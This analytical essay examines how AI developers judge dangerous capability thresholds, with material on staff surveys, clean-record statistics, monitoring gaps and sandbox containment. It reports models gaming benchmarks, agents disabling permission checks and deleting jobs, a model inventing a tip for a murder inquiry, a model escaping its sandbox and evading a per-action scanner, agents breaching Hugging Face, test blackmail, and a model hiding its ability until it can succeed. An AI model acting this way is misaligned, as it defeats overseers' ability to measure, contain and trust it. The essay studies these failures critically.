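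The task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a chip. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gives comparable figures for three models:

| Model | Scaffold | Best speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Standard | 252 times |
| Opus 4.6 | Standard | 190 times |
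| Opus 4.6 | Experimental | 427 times |
| Mythos Preview | Standard | 399 times |

Opus 4.6 fell just short of the 8-hour mark on the standard scaffold and looked weaker than its predecessor. It easily passed the 40-hour mark on the experimental scaffold, beating the standard result of Mythos Preview, which came two months later. These are best runs, so luck plays some part, but Anthropic took the result as a sign of "capability overhang", or ability that current tools don't bring out. A customer who builds a better scaffold after release can get the same kind of improvement, and nobody reruns the safety tests when that happens.

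Elicitation can also fail by accident. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited even models that could handle a million tokens (fragments of text) of working context to 200,000. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6 and reported that its earlier conclusions still held.

Scores can also be too high. In one test, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In another, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded runs that failed its checks and had people review the best runs. Evaluators therefore need to check for both overestimates and underestimates, although only an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

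The meaning of a failure also depends on how often a model has to succeed. An employee has to do nearly everything in the job reliably, so a few persistent weaknesses are good evidence that a model can't replace one, whereas an attacker may need only one success. If a model completes an attack in 1 of 20 independent attempts on average, someone who can try 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries five times has a 77% chance of seeing only failures. This is a reason to give models many attempts in testing. Anthropic did so in its hacking exercises, counting a challenge as solved if any of 30 tries worked.

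### What happens when a model passes everything

By February 2026, Anthropic could no longer rule out its next level of danger with most of the tests it had used to do so. Opus 4.6 solved close to 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and the company wrote that it could no longer use current benchmarks to track progress in cyber ability. In biology, the model passed the lower limit on all six short computational tasks for the first time. In AI research, it crossed the limits on most tasks, and Anthropic said it would stop using them.

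A developer in this position can write harder tests, and Anthropic says it may do so. But tests of week-long projects take a long time to write and run, and some of the weaknesses staff still noticed, such as poor judgement about priorities, are hard to grade automatically. A developer can also change the score it treats as a warning sign. In one biology trial, experts with a model's help wrote laboratory instructions for making a difficult virus, and graders counted the critical mistakes out of a possible 18. Anthropic had originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign. After more analysis and advice from experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8.

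| Model that helped | Time allowed | Average critical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |

Opus 4.5 was only 1.1 mistakes away from the warning sign under the old limit and 3.8 away under the new one, though the model had not changed. The new limit may be better, since a plan with four critical mistakes probably won't work in a laboratory. But moving a limit further away as models approach it invites suspicion, which a company can avoid by setting the number well before any model comes near it. The trial also gave the three groups different amounts of time, so the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 may have nothing to do with the models.

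That leaves personal judgement. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 4.5 that evaluations might need to depend more on expert judgements. Opus 4.5 had only just reached the limits in the AI research tests, so the company also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Three months later, the survey had become the main evidence.

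### The survey behind Opus 4.6

Anthropic had to determine whether Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold it called AI R&D-4. A model reaches this threshold when it can do the whole job of a fully remote junior researcher at the company. Anthropic worries that models that do AI research themselves might speed up progress until the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk no longer work.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of those last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with a person's help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that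 each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the result as 0 of 16.

Asking people to explain contradictory answers is sensible, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers pointed towards danger. If one in five of the other eleven had also misread the question, about two of them might have changed their answers in the opposite direction.

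The answer options were also very coarse. METR, which saw the questionnaire, reports that the lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the idea absurd would have ticked the same box as someone who put the chance at 45%, so complete agreement among the staff shows only that they all put it below 50%. To rule out a danger, a company needs to know that the probability is small, and the survey had no way to record that.

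The sample was also small. If 16 people chosen at random from a large staff all give the same answer, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic didn't choose these 16 at random. It deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles, because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who use a model less are also less able to judge it.

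Anthropic had not set in advance how many worried employees would be enough to stop a rule-out. It said only that it would expect many affirmative answers, across most or all research areas, if a model had reached the threshold. That standard seems too demanding. If even a quarter of the people who work with a model every day think it could soon replace a colleague, that is considerable evidence that it might, and a reason to investigate further before concluding that it can't.

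Anthropic acknowledged most of this. It called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold was unclear. It thought models were very likely to cross the threshold soon. Besides running the survey, Anthropic had also reviewed how staff actually used Opus 4.6 and found a significant number of tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found easy. This is probably better evidence than the survey for a threshold that requires a model to do the whole job.

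Anthropic also admitted that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. A model with dangerous goals could have used this opportunity to make itself look less capable, and changing the questionnaire would not solve that problem. Anthropic didn't think the risk was significant, because it had found no sign of such goals in the model.

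Anthropic's later summary, the *Risk Report* (2026), also dated February, leaves out some of these doubts. It says that Opus 4.6 is "far from being able to fully automate" the activities needed for research and development in key fields, and it rates the resulting risk as very low. The two documents don't strictly contradict each other, because automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior researcher. Still, a manager who read only the summary would not have learned that the main evidence concerned the easier task, or that the system card had described the margin as unclear.

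### A right answer from inadequate evidence

METR (2026) published a review of this part of the Risk Report on 8 May. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

METR noticed a miscount. One of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly said the chance was below 50%, but Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

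METR also thought the questionnaire's wording could have biased people towards low estimates. The title mentioned the safety level at stake, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it noted that people may be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)" or letting people choose their own percentage.

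More fundamentally, METR doubts the first step of the argument from inability, which is that dangerous acceleration requires full automation. If AI systems ran all the experiments, wrote all the code and analysed all the results, while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up enormously. A survey about whether a model can completely replace a researcher wouldn't detect this, however carefully the company worded it, because a model can be dangerous without that ability.

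METR still accepted the conclusion because of its own evaluations of the model and because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field. The second reason is the clean-record rule. One weakness of that rule is that the record didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model, so it can show that the decision turned out well but not that it was well founded. The review also came out a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review doesn't apply to.

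Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review, which is a reason to read it with caution. Anthropic did not block the review or remove anything from it, and METR says it wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

### Can people judge what AI does for their own work?

Asking staff is useful because they see a model deal with unclear instructions, changing plans and large bodies of code, which few fixed tests include. The 16 employees described specific weaknesses in Opus 4.6. It missed the effects of changes that no automated test covered, struggled to revise a plan when new information arrived, and lacked "taste" in finding simple solutions.

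Their estimates of how much the model raised their productivity were much less consistent, ranging from 30% to 700% with a median of 100%. Some of this range reflects real differences between jobs, but some probably reflects how hard the question is. Based on its own experiments, METR doubts that people answer such questions accurately.

In the best known of these, published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with the tools. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is a poor guide to the effect of newer ones. The result matters for surveys because skilled people misjudged whether AI had helped or hindered them, even right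 after doing the work.

The programmers overestimated AI, an error that would make a staff survey too cautious. But people who build models have underestimated the pace of progress. When Anthropic tested the cyber abilities of Opus 4.6, it saw signs of abilities it had expected to appear later. A survey that asks what a model could do in three months with better tools could produce either error, and nobody can say which will be larger.

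Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest which parts of such a survey to trust. Staff get quick feedback on whether a model has handled their code badly, so their lists of weaknesses deserve some weight. But they get almost none on what the model could have done with a scaffold nobody has built yet. METR was particularly sceptical of estimates of this upper limit on capability from people who hadn't used the model for long.

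### From the survey to one person's judgement

Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview in April 2026, with 18 participants. It asked fewer questions afterwards and put less weight on the result.

| Model | People asked | Thought it could replace an entry-level researcher, now or within three months | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 heavy users | 0 | Tests, survey and general impressions |
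| Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in varied roles | 5 at first; none clearly after follow-up | Survey and general impressions |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 said it already could; 4 gave it a 50% chance | One officer's judgement, based on staff experience |

Anthropic suspected that the numbers for Mythos Preview would also have fallen after a conversation, but it didn't hold any this time. The raw results for the last two models are nearly the same, 31% and 28%, although Anthropic found Mythos Preview clearly more capable on its tests. The two groups differed, and the wording may have too, but the similar results may mean that the measure doesn't track capability well.

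Anthropic concluded that the survey was consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for a researcher. The commentator Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic should instead have asked whether the answers ruled out the model being a replacement, and he thought they didn't. His objection rests on the difference between failing to detect an ability and ruling it out.

By then the survey no longer matched the threshold either. Under a newer version of Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if automation has dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition partly addresses METR's objection about partial automation. Anthropic argued that doubling each person's output would speed up progress by much less than a factor of two, and that it would notice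 a model with extreme skill in a few key areas. But it admitted that its confidence had fallen moderately.

The main reason Anthropic gave for its verdict was that staff had used Mythos Preview extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made this qualitative judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic called the judgement informed but said its basis was inherently difficult to make clear to outsiders.

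Anthropic therefore published examples of the model's failures. In one, a user asked for a technical tutorial and found four factual errors in it, some after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model reran identical code about 160 times, looking for a lucky measurement to record as its best. Such examples make the judgement easier to understand, and they are some evidence for a threshold about replacing whole jobs. But Anthropic picked them to illustrate a conclusion it had already reached, and human researchers make embarrassing mistakes too.

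Anthropic's confidence seems to have kept falling. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in the second report, but was noticeably less confident in it because the best tests had saturated. The post describes this rating as unchanged, although the February summary had put the risk at "very low".

### Reversing the burden of proof

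A developer that can't rule out a dangerous ability can act as though the model has it, and apply safeguards until someone shows that it doesn't. This reverses the usual rule of thumb, under which developers add safeguards only after someone shows that the model has the ability.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025. It hadn't established that the model gave dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models. OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on websites by itself. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

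Anthropic compared its handling of Opus 4.6 to the Opus 4 decision. It maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, but still wrote the report its policy required for models above that threshold, which covers whether the model might sabotage the company's work and what would prevent this. Anthropic had promised three months earlier to write such a report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It said this would let it comply with its policy without having to make difficult decisions about borderline cases.

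The best feature of this arrangement is probably that the company commits to the safeguard in advance. A test result or survey then can't delay it, and staff have less reason to want a reassuring answer. But the company still has to judge what the model can do. The February Risk Report's case against sabotage includes the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't undermine Anthropic's assessment of its goals. That is another argument from inability, and it needs tests and elicitation as much as the first one did.

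Anthropic didn't apply the reversed rule everywhere. It wrote that it had a "substantial degree of uncertainty" about whether Opus 4.6 was below its next threshold for biological weapons, and that ruling out the threshold was less clear than it would like. It still judged that the model was below the threshold and kept the existing level of protection. It based this on evidence that included tests by more than a dozen experts, who found the model fast and knowledgeable but not consistently original, and a virus trial in which the plans still contained several critical mistakes. Caution would have required a higher level of protection in biology, whereas in AI research it required only a report and a level of security that the company already had. The reversed rule seems easier to follow when it requires few new measures, though Anthropic doesn't give that burden as a reason.

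### What needless restriction costs

Stricter protections can be a considerable burden for a widely used model. In February 2026, Anthropic's included automated filters that checked conversations in real time, manual vetting of users who wanted an exemption, payments to outsiders who found ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model. Its lower level of protection consisted mainly of training the model to refuse harmful requests and giving people a way to report faults.

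People with legitimate work in the restricted field lose the most. In biology, the skills that make a model worrying are largely the ones that make it useful. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions caused Fable 5 to hand the user over to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic's own research suggests how much help a biologist might lose as a result. It asked 20 people with doctorates in molecular biology to write plans for new laboratory methods, and those who could use a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet.

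OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the standard example of caution about a model that proved harmless. Zvi agrees that the concern sounds funny now but thinks it was highly reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what effect convincing machine-written text would have. He contrasts it with Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, which was based on the model's demonstrated skill at finding unknown software flaws rather than on a general fear. The comparison supports caution that ends when evidence arrives. The drawbacks of a delay are limited if the company uses the time to learn more, while those of a filter continue for as long as nobody reviews it.

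Whether precaution is worthwhile can be put as a simple inequality. A safeguard pays for itself if:

p × H × e > C

A safeguard is worth adding if *peH* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* is the expected harm if it does and the company adds no safeguard, *e* is the share of that harm the safeguard prevents, and *C* is the safeguard's cost, including the value of the uses it blocks. Suppose *H* is $10 billion, the safeguard prevents 80% of it, and the cost is $50 million. The safeguard is then worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.6%. If blocking useful work raises the cost to $2 billion, *p* has to be above 25%.

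These two cases call for very different decisions, and both break-even points fall within the range that Anthropic's employees could only describe as "<50%".

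## What does a record without accidents prove?

METR accepted that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because months of public use had produced no credible report of it. People often use this argument because it is easy to understand and deployment produces the evidence without extra work. An uneventful record is evidence, but a short calculation shows that it is usually weaker than people expect.

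### How much 300 clean runs can show

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of runs, independently each time. The chance of no failure in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula that gives a tester's chance of missing a rare fault. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

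After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The bound means only that a system with a higher failure rate would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during those 300 runs.

A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million runs. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 runs will fail about 100 times in a million, and 300 trial runs have only a 3% chance of including a failure. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 clean runs.

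The formula also assumes that every run came from the same system. After a company changes the model, the old runs are weaker evidence about the new model. A simple correction is to count each old run as a fraction of a new run, much as statisticians do when they reuse data from earlier clinical trials.

| Weight of each old run | 300 clean runs count as | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
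| 1 (same system) | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 30 | About 10% |
| 0 | 0 | No bound |

To decide how much weight the record deserves, someone has to judge how similar the two systems are, which the record itself doesn't show. The clean-record rule therefore depends on the resemblance rule. The weight can also differ by kind of failure. If an update lets a chatbot send email for the first time, its old record may still be strong evidence about rude answers but provides none about harmful emails.

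Runs can also be too alike to count separately. If 300 runs came from 10 customers, and a fault depends on how a customer sets up the agent, the record is closer to 10 independent trials. The bound is then about 26%.

Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. If *w* is the weight of each run and *d* is the share of failures that would come to light, the bound becomes roughly:

3 / (n × w × d)

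Suppose a company runs an unchanged system a million times, checks a random 0.2% of the runs, and finds nothing wrong. It has checked only 2,000 runs, so up to about 0.15% of the million, or 1,500 runs, could still be failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that one of Anthropic's monitors samples some internal traffic from tool-using models at this 0.2% rate, though Anthropic covers other traffic much more heavily. Even the 0.15% figure holds only if the monitor recognises every failure in its sample. thezvi reports that a later stage of Anthropic's monitoring, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, also lost most of the true alarms in two cases.

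### Eleven months without an alert

In one part of Anthropic's business, *d* was close to zero. In May 2025, the company began deploying models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their answers.

According to The Next Web, a software setting meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the log of conversations that the filters would have flagged. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that outside vendors vetted these people, and that many vendors had no screening that could stop even a low-level malicious actor. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026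 such an actor could probably have got a job with one of them.

During those months, nobody at Anthropic received an alert about biological misuse from these platforms. This was no evidence of safety, because no alert would have arrived even if a hundred contractors had been asking for help with a weapon. Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report while the gap was open. It has since admitted that the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk, so nobody writing it had a reason to ask why no alerts came from them.

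After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the retained conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations whose content might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

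This review is much better evidence than the eleven quiet months, but it could have missed misuse by a red-teamer. Anthropic notes in a footnote that a malicious person could have got in through a red-teaming role, and that job would have given them an excuse for asking dangerous questions. Reviewers found nothing in the 30 red-teaming transcripts they checked, but up to about 35 of the 378 could still have been bad. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. That conclusion seems fair, but it rests on the later search and on how such weapons are made, not on the quiet months.

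Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have "other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is right, because a company that discovers it had been missing one kind of problem should put less trust in its other clean records.

Some of Anthropic's other discoveries in 2026 owed a lot to luck. It learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. It found an unmonitored agent because the agent had deleted a large number of computing jobs. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that an earlier search had missed, which showed that a model had got into an outside system in January.

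### How people come to accept a known fault

A record can also look clean because people have stopped counting some faults as faults. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The accident began with the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The engineers investigated and judged the risk acceptable, because they calculated that a ring could lose more material and still hold, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. The damage recurred on later flights, sometimes worse, and each time they found reasons to treat it as within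 the limits of what they understood. By the night before the launch, when engineers at the company that made the boosters warned about the cold weather, NASA had years of flights suggesting that a shuttle could survive damaged rings.

Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules. They had held reviews, written analyses and approved each flight through the proper channels. But their idea of what was normal had gradually shifted. Such a shift is hard to catch, because an auditor who checks whether staff followed procedure would find that they had.

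The flight record was also short. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which gives an upper bound of about 12% on the chance of losing one per flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of this chance ran from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that management gave the lower figures. Supporting the 1 in 100,000 estimate from the record alone would take about 300,000 flights without losing a crew.

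In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to the gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. These models don't follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can make them behave worse with prompt injection. Companies still let the models' output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time nothing bad happens, and companies relax their checks or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger mainly argues that they mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security.

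In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short post about Rehberger's essay, the programmer Willison (2025) also worries about incentives. He asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes headline-grabbing economic harm. He summarises Vaughan's idea as organisations getting away with ignoring or relaxing their safety rules until this becomes part of their culture. This doesn't quite match her account of Challenger, in which the engineers were conscientious and the reviews took place.

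Some evidence from AI work fits the analogy. The developer who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that "everyone" skips an agent's intermediate steps was describing a shortcut that had become normal among colleagues. *Normalization of deviance* (Luu, 2015) gives many similar anecdotes from ordinary software companies, so the habit would not be new to the industry. The agent that deleted computing jobs at Anthropic is a more serious example. An employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited made it start other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted the jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

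thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning in protest. He says that AI companies aren't being nearly careful enough and that fixing this will take changes to their culture as well as rules and laws. Robinson was well placed to judge, but this is one person's view, and it doesn't show how any particular standard slipped.

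Vaughan could trace how the official judgement of one fault changed from flight to flight. Nobody has published a comparable history of an AI company, so for now the claim that AI developers are repeating NASA's mistake is mostly an analogy. The failures at OpenAI that thezvi says led up to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, may eventually provide material for one. The filter gap doesn't fit Vaughan's idea at all, because people can't get used to a fault they don't know about.

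If agents make fewer mistakes, it makes sense to check them less often, so less checking isn't always a sign of normalization. Rehberger would need to show that companies are relaxing their checks faster than the risk is falling, and he doesn't measure either trend.

A better candidate may be the small misbehaviours that developers find, explain and accept. Anthropic did not treat Opus 5's rare attempts to get around restrictions as a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish a user's task. That could well be correct, and Anthropic did count the attempts. But thezvi doubts that dangerous misbehaviour would look clearly different from what the company already detects and tolerates. If it doesn't, each accepted case makes the next a bit easier to dismiss, as happened with the O-rings.

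### What people learn from a lucky escape

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by luck didn't. It ought to be a warning, but in a series of experiments, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often treat it as reassurance.

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) describes an experiment in which people assessed the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had made some questionable decisions, such as not investigating a possible design flaw. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or was saved by luck after the flaw caused trouble. People rated the lucky manager about as well as the successful one, and better than the one whose mission failed.

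In another experiment, participants decided whether a Mars rover should drive on through a dust storm or stop and wait. Some learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. They were more willing to drive on than the others, though both groups had the same figure for the chance of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the rover's surviving earlier storms made the danger feel smaller.

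Surviving a danger a few times is weak evidence that the danger is small. If each storm has a 40% chance of wrecking a rover, the rover still has about a 22% chance of surviving three storms (0.6³).

It is rational to feel somewhat safer after coming through unharmed if the odds were uncertain to begin with, because the outcome is some evidence that the odds are good. In real life, people rarely know the odds. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of damage is 40% in every storm or 10% in every storm. Before any storms, they should expect a 25% chance of damage in the next one. After three harmless storms, they should expect about 17%. In the rover experiment the odds were not uncertain, so the change in behaviour looks like an error.

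AI developers usually don't know whether luck explains why a system has caused no damage, so its record should give them some reassurance. It should give them much less when they know that only luck prevented damage. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern appeared in scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, among others. None of this work was about AI, and people may choose differently when their own product is at stake.

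An incident reported in Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) shows what a near miss can look like in AI work. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to create and carry out examples of how to use web pages. The model found a page about an unsolved killing, filled in the tip form with an invented clue, and submitted it. The message never reached the investigators because it was classed as spam. The instructions had ruled out several sensitive actions but hadn't mentioned submitting forms.

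A spam filter that Anthropic didn't control prevented harm in this incident. Recording the incident as harmless would be accurate, but the lack of harm isn't evidence in favor of the model or the instructions. Anthropic treated this and similar incidents as a warning, and restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its controls worked.

### When experience is good evidence

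Operating experience is still useful evidence. Three hundred clean runs rule out a system that fails one time in ten, and use by real customers covers situations that no tester would think of. A clean record deserves weight if failures are visible, somebody has measured how much the system has been used, and the system hasn't changed.

Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had got into outside systems shows how much work it can take to count incidents. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked which period, models and types of test the transcripts covered, and whether Anthropic could now say that there were no other incidents. These were good questions, because a count means little unless people know what it includes.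 A fourth incident, from January, soon turned up in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

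That is a far better record than the one Anthropic had in July. Still, dividing four incidents by 481 million would give a misleading rate, because the search deliberately included many transcripts in which a model may have had no way to reach an outside system. Finding four known incidents again is also only a small test of the search, since a method that catches half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot.

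Sometimes a lack of accidents is convincing because many people have tried to cause one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* applies this argument to attackers who might hijack agents exempt from the company's biological filters. A reliable way to take over other people's agents would be worth money to anyone who wanted free computing for ordinary work. As far as anyone knows, nobody has managed it on a significant scale, which suggests it is hard. This argument is stronger than the reasoning Rehberger criticises, because it explains why attacks would probably have occurred by now if they were easy. It still depends on somebody noticing the attacks that do occur, and on attackers not getting better tools.

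The requirement that the system hasn't changed is the hardest to meet, because developers keep replacing their systems. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models makes severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the current ones. It also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. The company asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review this part of the report. Clubic reports that the review found the low risk rating defensible but noted that the arguments depend heavily on current models' limited ability to evade oversight and will weaken as that ability grows.

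thezvi gives a reason to expect such a change to be sudden. A capable model that understood the costs of getting caught might not try a harmful strategy until it had a good chance of succeeding. It could then have the ability for some time without using it. Its record would stay clean throughout, and so would the records of weaker models before it. If that is right, even a weight of one tenth for old runs could be too generous for this kind of harm. The argument matters much less for ordinary faults, such as deleting the wrong files, since a model doesn't wait for a good moment to make a mistake.

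Training can also improve a record without making the system equally safe elsewhere. In one 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs. Exame reports that by May 2026 Anthropic had changed its training, and several later models never attempted blackmail on the original test. Anthropic warned that the models' prior knowledge of the test might have affected this result, and that the result didn't guarantee safety in other situations.

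A company can deal with part of this problem by restarting the count whenever it makes a large change. It could release a new agent in stages, as the Microsoft teams do with new features, and monitor every run. After 3,000 clean runs the bound would be about 0.1%, and the company wouldn't have to guess how far the old model's record applies to the new one. This is a sensible way to learn about faults that the company can detect and repair. It works badly for catastrophes, because showing that the chance is below one in a million per run would take about three million clean runs, and the company would have to accept the risk of a catastrophe in each of them.

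## What happened to trust in containment when agents became more persistent?

Releasing an agent in stages works only if its early mistakes stay where people can see and undo them. Developers therefore depend on sandboxes, and they often trust a sandbox because many agents have worked inside it and none has got out. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model whose behaviour gave a reason to doubt that kind of evidence.

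### What had kept earlier models inside

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI reported that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one trial, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The sandbox should have blocked the submission, but after an hour the model found a weakness and posted its work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

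The sandbox's good record had therefore depended partly on models stopping after a few failed attempts to escape. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and that an older model stops after three attempts per task. Over 1,000 tasks it makes 3,000 attempts, and there is about a 74% chance that all of them fail and the developer sees 1,000 clean runs. A newer model that makes 3,000 attempts during a single task has about a 26% chance of escaping the same sandbox in that one run. A count of clean runs is therefore misleading, because the risk depends on the number of attempts. The example also understates the risk from a capable agent, which can learn from its failed attempts.

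In another case, the model's persistence defeated a scanner that judged one action at a time. The scanner blocked something the model was trying to do, and the model found a way to do it that the scanner would not recognise. The model openly stated what it was doing. OpenAI concluded that every step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome isn't, and it built a monitor that follows the whole course of a model's work.

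### The decisions before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, its staff found evidence that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and cooperation between agents. OpenAI's accounts don't make clear whether the same model entered the contest.

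OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, gives dates for the main decisions but few reasons for them. The assumptions behind each decision are therefore inferred from what staff knew and did.

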